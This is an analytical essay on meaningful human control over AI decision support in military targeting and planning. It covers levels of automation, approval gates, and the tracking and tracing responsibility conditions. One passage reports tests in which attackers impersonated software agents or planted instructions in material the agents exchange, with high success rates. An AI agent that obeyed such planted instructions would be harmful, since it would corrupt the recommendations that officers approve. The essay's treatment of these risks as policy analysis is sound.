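# Meaningful Human Control over AI Decision Support in Military Targeting and Planning, and the Limits of Inspectability

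## How targeting and planning work, and where AI enters

A military decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts how it may develop or recommends what to do about it, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, rank them and draft plans. A commander who approves a strike that the software recommended has formally made the decision. But the software may have selected the target from thousands of candidates, filtered the facts the commander saw and ranked one option first, so it can be unclear who made the decision in practice.

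Lawyers, diplomats and officers debate this as a question of meaningful human control, which means human involvement that actually shapes the use of force and leaves someone answerable for it. They dispute the exact conditions, and Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, found no agreement even on whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each individual attack. Inspectability, the degree to which a person can examine and check a stated part of a system, bears on the same question. It can differ from one part to another. For example, an officer may be able to read a proposed order and check it against the map, but not know why the software proposed that order instead of another.

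Much of the public debate has been about autonomous weapons, which can attack without further human action. Ekelhof, a legal researcher who attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners, thinks the debate should start with earlier decisions. A long series of them precedes the release of a weapon, and software can shape nearly all of them.

### The targeting cycle

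Armed forces call that series of decisions targeting. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published versions of the process into a cycle of four phases: setting objectives, developing targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. NATO's doctrine divides the same process into six phases.

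In the first phase, a commander turns political aims into military tasks. For a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and adds any limits. The joint force commander then works out what the force must achieve within those limits.

Target development, the second phase, turns a category such as "air defences" into a list of particular objects at particular places. Ekelhof describes five tasks in this phase, which overlap in practice. Analysts study an enemy system as a whole to find where it is vulnerable. They vet each candidate target, checking that the intelligence is correct and that the object does what they think it does. They validate it against the commander's objectives and the law. The land, sea, air and special forces then nominate targets for a joint list, and the staff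 ranks them. Analysing a system such as an oil refinery can take months. The team needs somebody who knows refineries, because an attack on the wrong part may start a fire that endangers people nearby and ruins the plant for good.

In the same phase of the four-part model, the staff matches weapons to targets and estimates collateral damage, which is unintended harm to civilians and their surroundings. A board of advisers and representatives of the different forces then reviews the targets with the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

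In the third phase, execution, a unit plans its own mission in finer detail, finds and tracks the target, and attacks it. In the fourth, the staff assesses what the attack did, and the findings feed back into the objectives. The phases overlap, and staffs often go back a step.

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern targeting and planning. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. All three rules apply during planning as well as at the moment of firing. Staff apply distinction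 when they clear the target list, and the commander uses the collateral damage estimate to weigh proportionality.

Even before AI, commanders approved work that many other people had done. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, though she does not vouch for the number. The opening question is therefore not entirely new, but with software, people no longer do all the work that the commander approves. When an analyst wrote an entry on the list, a commander who doubts it can send for the analyst and ask about it.

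### Planning and courses of action

Targeting is deciding what to attack and with what. Planning covers the whole mission, and its basic element is the course of action, a candidate plan that states which unit does what, where and when. A course of action might start as "Second battalion crosses the river at the northern bridge before dawn while the artillery fires on the far bank."

The US Army teaches its staffs a seven-step planning method. The first five steps in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, are receipt of the mission, mission analysis, and the development, analysis and comparison of courses of action. The Army Study Guide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP*, an unofficial training aid, lists the last two as approval of a course of action and production of orders. To analyze the courses of action, the staff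 usually holds a wargame, playing each plan through move by move against the enemy's likely replies. It then compares the surviving plans by rating them on criteria such as speed, risk or simplicity.

On paper this gives the commander a real choice, but practice often falls short. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the method, describes staffs that habitually produce one course of action that the commander has already directed, "with two throwaways". This habit matters as a baseline because critics of decision support sometimes compare it with a deliberation that does not take place. Software that laid out several serious alternatives would be an improvement, though it could also reproduce the habit by offering one serious plan and two weak ones.

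### Describe, predict, recommend

Suppose a drone films a vehicle under some trees. Software can describe the vehicle as probably a missile launcher, predict that it will probably move after dark, or recommend attacking it before dusk with the aircraft now to the south. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these three functions and add that a system may perform any one without the others.

Staff can use AI descriptions in mission analysis, in studying enemy systems and in assessing damage after an attack. They can use its predictions in wargaming and collateral damage estimates, and its recommendations when ranking targets, matching weapons to them or comparing courses of action. Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful AI support for the first phase of targeting, setting objectives, is still more an aspiration than a reality.

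Ekelhof gives a good reason to worry about description as well as recommendation. A program that sorts a mass of data and displays a small part of it shapes what the officer believes about the battlefield, and the officer cannot approve, reject or query a target the program never displayed. The two functions also overlap. Blanchard and Bruun mention systems that mark a person as a possible target because the person's pattern of life, the record of daily movements and habits, resembles that of people already under suspicion. The output may look like a description of the person, but it works as a recommendation when it appears on a target list.

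The word "support" also presumes a benefit to the human decision-maker. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the term because it is widely used, but warn that this benefit should first be demonstrated.

### From written rules to trained networks

Armed forces have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, and the early ones ran on rules that people wrote by hand rather than on AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that anyone who doubts the answer can read.

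Newer systems mostly learn their rules from data, commonly with a neural network, which is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. If the input is a photograph, the network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as turning negative sums into zero. The results then pass through many more layers of the same kind, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as 0.9 for "truck". The score need not equal the chance that the label is right. Developers set the weights through training. They run the network on many images that people have already labelled, and after each batch a procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

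A planner has no answer key of this sort, since nobody can label every situation with the correct move. Reinforcement learning replaces the answer key with a score. Take a program that must send a patrol to a river crossing, either along a ridge or through a valley. The ridge takes two hours, and the enemy spots three patrols in ten there. The valley takes five hours, and the enemy spots one in twenty. The designers write a reward function, the numerical score that the system learns to maximise: 10 points for reaching the crossing, minus 1 for every hour on the way, minus 20 if the enemy spots the patrol, which for simplicity gets through all the same. The average scores are then

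- ridge: 10 − 2 − (0.30 × 20) = 2
- valley: 10 − 5 − (0.05 × 20) = 4

The program starts without these averages and tries both routes many times in a simulation. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that choices that scored well become more likely. The program may pick each route half the time at first, but by the end it almost always picks the valley. The learned rule that maps a situation to an action is called the policy, a technical term unrelated to government policy. A person could compare two routes by hand, but a planner for a real force would face many units and far more situations than anyone could list in advance. In that case, a neural network can serve as the policy, taking positions, fuel and weather as inputs and producing a score for each available action.

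In this example, somebody decided that being discovered is as bad as a twenty-hour delay. The resulting order is "take the valley", and an officer could check it for fuel, distance and timing without learning of that judgement.

### The main kinds of software

Image classifiers mainly describe what is in pictures and video by labeling objects. Military versions search drone and satellite feeds for tanks, aircraft, weapons or soldiers.

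Data-fusion platforms combine many sources into one picture. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) discusses MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says it also alerts users when conditions they have defined are met. Such a platform usually contains several trained models as well as hand-written rules, so a question about how "the AI" reached a result may have no single answer.

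Reinforcement-learning planners are among the systems that recommend actions. Wood and colleagues describe Centaur, a system from the German firm Helsing that learned air combat in simulation and then flew a Gripen fighter against a piloted one, with a person on board to supervise. Centaur flies an aircraft rather than advising a staff, but it uses the learning method from the patrol example, which a planner would apply to units on a map.

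Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Vendors advertise them for summaries, briefings and draft reports. They can also make recommendations. For example, Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for destroying a given target. Such a model can generate a fluent explanation of its recommendation, which neither a classifier nor a learned policy does by itself. However, the explanation may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

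The best-known system that combines several of these kinds is Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Defense Department. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it marks possible targets in live imagery, places them on a shared map and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at over 100,000, about twice the figure for January.

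### Why armed forces want these tools

The oldest argument for using AI is that sensors collect more than people can look at. Ekelhof writes that one person would have needed 24 years without sleep to watch the video that military drones recorded in 2008, and that analysts processed only 10 to 15 percent of what came in. A single video feed from one drone occupied at least three technicians. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven, the programme from which Maven Smart System grew, initially to have software take over part of the watching. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who directed it at the start, has since said that people in the old system spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and 97 percent on putting the data together. His figures come from an interview and are hardly measurements, but nobody in this literature disputes that putting the data together took more time than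 analysing it.

Speed also matters to commanders because they need to keep enough targets prepared. NATO members found in the Balkans, in Libya and in the campaign against Islamic State that they easily overestimated their capacity to do this. A force that makes this mistake can run out of targets within days or weeks. After that it mostly reacts to events, with less time for the vetting and legal review that the cycle demands. Defense One reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes, with possible targets already marked.

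AI can also reduce the number of staff needed. Some of the saving is in routine work. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. The boldest claim is about targeting. CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes an assessment from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell that had used more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. The result is impressive, but it compares an exercise with a war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour or judgement. A headcount cannot establish that, because it doesn't show how carefully the 20 people examined each target.

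The last argument is that better software could protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun report that some commentators expect AI to improve collateral damage estimates, for instance by mapping the critical infrastructure around a target so that planners know what else a bomb would disrupt. AI could also take over routine work and leave analysts more time to think. Both benefits seem plausible, but the second depends on whether a headquarters uses the time saved to re-examine a target or to move on to the next one.

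## The line between advice and autonomy

Except for Centaur, the tools described so far leave the attack to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. By definition, a system cannot be both an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system at the same time. But armed forces can turn one into something close to the other by changing a setting, adding a data link or shortening the time for review, and then it is hard to tell from the label who is choosing the targets.

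### Where each system sits and how it does harm

Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with AI decision support systems for governments that were unsure whether to negotiate about them together. In their account, an autonomous weapon works from a target profile, which describes what to attack in terms that sensors can detect, such as the signal of a certain type of radar. The weapon need not contain any AI, and some people class landmines as autonomous weapons. Even if an operator watches the weapon and can stop it, it still counts as autonomous because it will attack without the operator's input.

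Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support also serves the phases before and after it. A person who launches an autonomous weapon makes a general decision, such as "attack radars of this type in this valley until noon", and the weapon then selects and attacks individual targets. With decision support, a person decides on each attack, such as whether to strike a particular radar now.

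If the software controlling an autonomous weapon mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, the weapon attacks the tractor unless something stops it. If the software is used to advise a headquarters, someone must believe the report and act on it before the mistake causes harm. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore restrict the types of target, the area and the duration beforehand, or give an operator a way to stop the weapon. For decision support, the important safeguards let users challenge, correct or disregard what the software shows them.

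A small calculation shows how much the human step is worth. Let N be the number of objects that the software marks as targets, e the share of those marks that are wrong, and c the share of wrong marks that reviewers catch. If the headquarters attacks everything that its reviewers do not reject, and they reject only errors, then

wrong attacks = N × e × (1 − c)

With 100 marks, 5 percent of them wrong, and reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors, there is 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 wrong attack. An unsupervised weapon with the same software has c = 0 and makes 5 wrong attacks. The reviewers prevent four of the five only because the example assumes a high c. Haste lowers c, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. The gain also disappears if the software lets the headquarters attack more, since with 500 marks and the same e and c there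 are again 5 wrong attacks. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that faster decisions can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, before better information about the target arrives.

Blanchard and Bruun also concede that the line between the two kinds blurs during execution. In the manual mode of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In auto-fire mode, the same hardware engages the target by itself. They conclude that the category depends on the configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements, and that drawing a sharp line is a policy choice.

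Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, draws the line by what a system can do. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports that at a panel in The Hague she counted software as "decision-making" if it can connect data processing with the use of force, whether or not a human has a role in between. The Patriot is a decision-making system by that test, even in manual mode. An inspector could apply the test by examining the system's connections, and nobody could evade it by changing a setting. But the system gets the same label whether its crew studies every radar track or has switched to auto-fire.

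### Levels of automation

Engineers who study how people work with machines have long graded automation by degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a scale of ten levels, which runs in outline as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
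4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It selects and acts by itself and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are forms of advice, and from level 7 on the computer acts before any person can object. The difficult boundary is between level 5, which engineers call management by consent, and level 6, management by exception. The screen may look almost the same at both, with one proposal and a couple of buttons, but if the operator leaves the desk, the process stops at level 5 and continues at level 6.

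Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to programs that help people explore data in charts, and found only five of the ten levels among them. One program operated at more than one level because one of its modules suggested only a single next step. A military platform with dozens of modules would be even harder to place. Parasuraman and colleagues allow for this by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A targeting system might then be graded at a high level for gathering and analysis, and at level 5 for the attack.

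Even with four grades, the scale leaves out things that matter in a headquarters. It accounts for the person's time only at level 6. Narrowing a complete set of options to a few is a single step near the bottom of the scale, although it may remove the option a commander would have preferred.

### Five questions and five hard cases

For targeting and planning, five questions are more informative than a label or a level.

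- Who generates the options? If software writes all the plans, the staff can choose only among plans of the kind it is able to write.
- Who discards options before anyone sees them? A cut-off score can do this, and so can a limit on how many entries fit on a screen.
- Who selects? Choosing among several plans is more than answering yes or no to one.
- What happens if the person does nothing?
- How long does the person have? Klonowska pointed out, in Woodcock's account, that one, three or five hours with the same software allow very different interactions.

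The answers can change from one step of the targeting cycle to the next, so a staff would have to ask the questions about each decision separately. Here are the answers for five arrangements that are hard to label.

| Arrangement | Who generates | Who discards unseen | Who selects | If the person does nothing | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue with an accept button | Software | Software | A person, one entry at a time | No attack | Length of shift divided by length of queue |
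| System that proceeds unless vetoed | Software | Software | Software, subject to the veto | The attack goes ahead | The veto period |
| Filter that silently drops candidates | Software or staff | Software | A person, from what remains | No attack | Possibly ample, but only for what remains |
| One approval, then machines execute | Staff or software for the plan, machines for attacks within it | Staff or software before approval, machines after it | A person for the plan, machines for attacks within it | Attacks continue after approval | Possibly ample before approval, little or none after |
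| Recommended list in an autonomous weapon | Software | Software | A person for the list, the weapon for each attack | Attacks continue after launch | The time for reading the list |

Officers need time to judge each recommendation, even when the software looks purely advisory because no attack follows until they press an accept button. An officer with 240 entries and an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If the software gets faster and the queue grows to 960, the officer has thirty seconds, although the button, the officer's authority and the legal category have not changed. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher in military human-machine teaming, suggested at the panel in The Hague that software could present the pros and cons of several actions so that users take a more critical stance. That is good advice for a staff with an hour, but an officer with thirty seconds per entry has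 no time to read the extra text.

The consequences of pressing the button also matter. It may send the entry to a target board in one headquarters and coordinates to a launcher in another. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that link decision support to fire control, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for the user. Such a link removes the later stages at which somebody else might have noticed a mistake.

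A veto arrangement differs from a consent arrangement when the operator falls behind. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong and spread evenly, and the operator can examine 60 before the deadline. If each attack needs consent, the other 40 lapse, but if each proceeds unless vetoed, those 40 go ahead, including about 4 wrong ones. There is a real argument for accepting this in missile defence, where the operator may have only seconds and doing nothing can also kill people. But a veto system that controls a weapon is an autonomous weapon under the definition above, however attentive the operator is. Software that adds an object to a target list unless an analyst objects within the hour is harder to classify. It is still decision support, but the board that reviews the list may believe that an analyst agreed to an entry when the analyst was too busy to object.

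A filter can take an important choice away from a commander who does everything properly. Suppose software compares four ways of destroying a bridge. A night attack with a small bomb would probably kill two civilians, and each of the three daytime attacks would probably kill between nine and fifteen. The program discards the night attack because it would end forty minutes after a deadline in the settings. The commander, who could have moved the deadline with one telephone call, studies the remaining plans for two hours and picks the one with nine expected deaths. The commander had time and could have refused all three plans, but never got to choose between moving the deadline and accepting more civilian deaths. No headquarters can do without filters, but the software can list each discarded plan with the rule that removed it, so that the commander can look up what is missing.

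Suppose that at six in the morning a commander gives a single approval to a plan for drones to destroy the artillery in a wood by noon. At nine, families fleeing a nearby village enter the wood. Whether the commander is still in control depends on what the drones select after the approval, and Wood and colleagues describe a wide range of autonomy. With "last-mile" autonomy, a weapon picks the final target within narrow limits that operators have set, or takes over only when it loses its connection to them. With full mission autonomy, a system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. If the plan named one gun and the drone only flies the last kilometre alone, the commander chose that gun, but drones that attack whatever they classify as artillery are selecting among objects that no person has looked at. The families are in danger in both cases, but more so in the second,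 where the commander does not know which part of the wood the drones will strike. Blanchard and Bruun note that a legal assessment made before activation can become out of date in this way, particularly in changing surroundings or over long periods.

In the last arrangement, software recommends a target list, an officer approves it, and a crew loads it into an autonomous weapon, which finds the listed objects and attacks them. The weapon checks whether an object matches its entry on the list but cannot check whether the entry should be there, so it will not catch mistakes in the list, though the officer may count on it to do so. Suppose 90 percent of the entries are correct and the weapon finds the right object 95 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so 85.5 percent of the attacks are right and 14.5 percent are wrong. The makers of either system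 could truthfully report a better figure for their own part. People act only on the list, perhaps hours before the attack.

### An approval gate and what it establishes

Designers often respond to such worries by requiring human approval. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for the Brazilian navy, army and air force. It consists of software agents, programs that use a large language model to plan steps, query databases and operate other software. A coordinating agent splits an officer's request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each of which can access only certain data and tools. A human must approve every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect.

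The agents' freedom depends on the type of work. In administration, they may query and consolidate non-sensitive data and write reports. At the operational level, they may propose courses of action, subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical level, where they may receive live sensor data, they may only issue alerts and suggestions, and any action that affects weapons stays under direct human control. Braga and colleagues have proposed this design but have not yet built a prototype.

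If the gate cannot be bypassed, it settles one of the five questions, because a recommendation has no effect when the person does nothing. The proposal also calls for logging, which could let investigators find out who approved what. The gate does not settle who generates or discards options, because that happens before a recommendation reaches it. The agents rank threats, targets and tasks by criteria that the command has set, and they generate the countermeasures. Each recommendation is supposed to come with a chain of evidence back to its sources, which helps an officer check it but does not include the options that the agents dropped. The rule covers only recommendations, so a summary of the situation need not pass the gate, even though the officer will rely on it when deciding what to approve.

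Approval would also not prove that nobody had tampered with the agents. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attackers impersonated agents or planted instructions in the material that agents exchange, with success rates of up to 100 percent where adequate safeguards were missing. Their design includes authentication and monitoring against such attacks, but if these defenses failed, the approving officer might still see a recommendation and list of sources that looked ordinary.

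For a future trial, they propose to measure how often people override the agents and how long approval takes, both as costs of human oversight. That heading is unfortunate, because an officer who approved everything within two seconds would have the lowest cost. The override rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. An officer who rejects 4 of 200 may have done perfectly if 4 were wrong, but has missed at least 36 if 40 were. A more promising measure is recall, the share of expert-defined courses of action that the agents also propose. Low recall would reveal missing options that the officer reviewing the recommendations could not have noticed.

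### One category or two

The argument for treating decision support separately from autonomous weapons is that a human acts between the recommendation and the attack. An officer deciding on a particular strike can judge distinction and proportionality on the facts at the time, refuse, and answer for the choice afterwards. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to make those judgements in advance, without knowing exactly when and where it will attack. The law on weapons also treats the two differently. States party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear how far it covers decision support.

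Advisory systems and autonomous weapons also tend to fail differently. Wood and colleagues argue that critics should stop talking about "AI" in general, because an objection to one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition by the American company Clearview AI raises the problem of false matches and ethnic bias. Primer's software, which picks out and summarises Russian speech in intercepted audio, may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Advice and autonomy differ in a similar way. Software that nominates targets lets people hand over the decision about who may die, and the way it presents a recommendation can make them more likely to accept it. They think a weapon with narrowly limited autonomy mostly raises the simpler problem of whether it works reliably.

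Wood and colleagues give the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They ask whether these frames, which would last less than ten hours as a film, are enough. Running time is a poor measure, since what matters is how varied the images are. But their concern is about how the missile recognizes targets, and teaching officers to question recommendations would not address it.

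Those who would treat decision support and autonomous weapons together doubt that the human always exercises real judgement. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze explains that decision support is not a formal topic in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons because, in theory, humans make the targeting decisions. Nadibaidze argues, however, that a person's presence does not guarantee judgement suited to the situation. Blanchard and Bruun describe the worst outcome as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, whose operator passively approves whatever the system recommends. In that case, c in the formula above is zero. If strict rules apply only to weapons that attack without human intervention, governments also have an incentive to escape those rules by having a person press a button to accept each recommendation.

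Defenders of the distinction between advice and autonomy can argue that a careless approval is still a human act. An investigator can hold the officer or the commander who set the pace to account, and calling their software an autonomous weapon might give both an excuse. This argument is convincing when the officer had ten minutes and used two seconds, but much less convincing when headquarters allowed only two seconds, because punishing the officer would leave the time limit in place.

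Merging the categories could also make talks on autonomous weapons superficial, Blanchard and Bruun warn, because the talks would have to cover all decision support, including supply planning and conflict forecasting. It would be more workable to keep the categories separate for duties that attach to weapons, such as legal review, but ask the five questions about any system that contributes to an attack. Inspectors would then ask how long the operator has and what happens if the operator does nothing, whether they are examining a Patriot battery or a target queue, which is not itself a weapon.

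## What meaningful human control requires

An inspector may know how long an officer has for each target and what happens if the officer does nothing, but still lack a standard for judging whether the officer is in control. Participants in the debate about meaningful human control have been trying to define one since 2013. Most had autonomous weapons in mind, so their definitions need some adjustment to apply to software that only advises.

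### From a campaign demand to a theory

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 Moyes urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and argued that efforts to prohibit them should centre on defining such control over individual attacks. In its briefings that year, the group asked that the people responsible for an attack have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a person take a positive action to start the attack, and that someone be accountable for it. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude perfunctory control, but Article 36 said little about where perfunctory control ends. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), still credit the group with putting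 the idea at the centre of the debate.

Moyes developed the concept of meaningful human control further with the researcher Heather Roff. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) was a briefing for a United Nations meeting of experts. Roff has since written, in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that even Moyes's earliest version of the concept did not require physical control over a weapon. She describes human control broadly, as the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war.

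*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, offers a fuller definition with three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, which rules out pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They must have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know of the target, the weapon and the situation. Finally, operators must be trained to control the weapon effectively, and developers must have designed and tested it for such control, so part of the control lies with people who may never see a battlefield.

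Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, found that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and set out to supply one. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, still wrote that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who stays indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, because even a strong reason to go out has no effect. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that belongs to somebody else. A person who settles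 an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that process and must answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people act, so people can remain responsible for tasks they hand to a machine.

Their tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The "system" includes operators as well as software, and the reasons can depend on plain facts, such as whether children are at the target. A correct response to the facts as they happen to be is not enough. Borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, they also ask what the system would do if the facts were different. For a strike, this comes to two conditions:

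- If there were a decisive reason against the strike, it would not happen.
- If there were good reason for the strike and no decisive reason against it, it would happen.

One example is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

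The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. No system does this perfectly, so someone has to set a threshold for how reliable the response must be. One can express this reliability as two rates: s, the share of wrongful strikes that the system stops, and g, the share of justified strikes that it lets through. Both must be high enough for the purpose. The reasons can be those of the system's designers or of legislators, not only the operator's. A system can be under meaningful human control even when these people pursue bad ends.

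The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that this person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own responsibility for its behaviour. This understanding can precede the harm. Drunk drivers may be incapable of responsible action when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Similarly, pilots should check before take-off, or have others check, that the aircraft's automation will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency.

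### The officer who did not read the file

Suppose software nominates a warehouse as a rocket store and attaches a six-page file. An officer approves the strike in three seconds without opening the file. The warehouse does contain rockets, nobody is nearby, and the strike is lawful.

The officer's own contribution fails the tracking test because the officer would have approved the strike even if page four had reported a clinic on the upper floor. An officer who approves everything has g = 100 percent and s = 0. If 5 of 100 such files mention a clinic, this officer is right 95 times but prevents none of the five wrongful strikes.

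Tracking applies to the whole system. If a lawyer reads every file beforehand and removes any target with a clinic in it, the system tracks that reason, and the officer adds nothing. If everyone earlier in the process relies on the officer to read the file, the system fails the test even though this strike was correct.

The tracing condition can give a different answer from the tracking condition. Suppose the officer is well trained, knows that about one nomination in twenty is wrong, and knows that approving means answering for the strike. The officer then understood the system and chose not to read the nomination, much as the driver chose to drink. The strike meets the tracing condition but may still fail the tracking condition, so finding somebody to blame does not show that the strike was under control. If instead the officer believes that the software screens out clinics, while its developers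 believe that the officer does, nobody has the required understanding and the strike fails the tracing condition too.

Reading the file would not always help. Kozlovski discusses a personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not. He knows that he is rejecting the applicant but not that he is discriminating, so he is not to blame in the ordinary way. The program gives him no explanation, so he cannot explain why it ranked her low. An officer who carefully reads a file containing only a photograph and a score is in a similar position.

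Philosophers disagree on whether such a person needs an explanation from the software. Kozlovski cites Baum and colleagues, who think decision-support systems should give reasons as human experts do. Kozlovski also cites a later book by Santoni de Sio, who considers explainable algorithms neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility. The answer probably depends on where the mistake lies. An officer with a current map can find the clinic without knowing why the software chose the warehouse. In Herbert's case the wrong lies in the reason itself, so checking the applicant's address and qualifications will not reveal it. The same may be true when software puts a man on a target list because his daily movements resemble a suspect's.

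Kozlovski's main objection to the tracking condition is that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. Suppose one plan will probably result in two more soldiers' deaths, and another will leave a town without power for a week. It may be that neither plan is better, yet they are not equally good. Software that gives each plan a single score will nearly always rank one above the other. A commander who sees only the ranking may not realise that there was still a choice to make.

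### The argument that approval is not control

The case against relying on approval alone can be set out in seven steps.

1. To control a strike, a person needs the facts that count for and against it.
2. The person must understand what those facts mean and where the software that supplied them tends to fail.
3. The person needs enough time to use this information and understanding.
4. The person needs the authority to refuse.
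5. A refusal must have a real chance of changing the outcome.
6. A person can approve a strike while lacking any of these.
7. Therefore, approval alone is not control.

Given step 6, the conclusion follows from any one of the first five premises, so a critic has to defeat all five. But anyone using the five as a checklist has to defend each one.

**Information.** The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* objects that this demand adds nothing because the law of armed conflict already requires combatants to obtain relevant information. This objection shows that the premise isn't new, but not that it is false. The officer in the example may have broken the existing rule, and the approval on record would look the same either way. Just Security's *Defining meaningful human control autonomous weapon systems* gives a harder case, a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond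 visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and still has meaningful control. But the premise doesn't require people to see the target directly. A radar track gives the pilot much more information than a screen that displayed only the word "engage" would.

**Understanding.** People control many things without knowing how they work. Wood's example is an office thermostat, which extends the will of someone who may have no idea how it works. But that person knows what happens when they turn the dial, and Wood also requires competence. Someone who launches an anti-tank weapon must know, for example, that it confuses tanks with bulldozers. The dispute is over how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski notes that the tracking and tracing framework deliberately leaves open whether a person must know only how a system typically behaves or also its inner logic. This makes premise 2 the hardest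 of the five to apply.

A fighter pilot, like an officer reviewing buildings as possible targets, may have only seconds to decide. But training and the rules of engagement have settled most of the pilot's decision in advance, and the pilot mainly has to judge whether the aircraft ahead is hostile. The officer has to assess new facts in every file.

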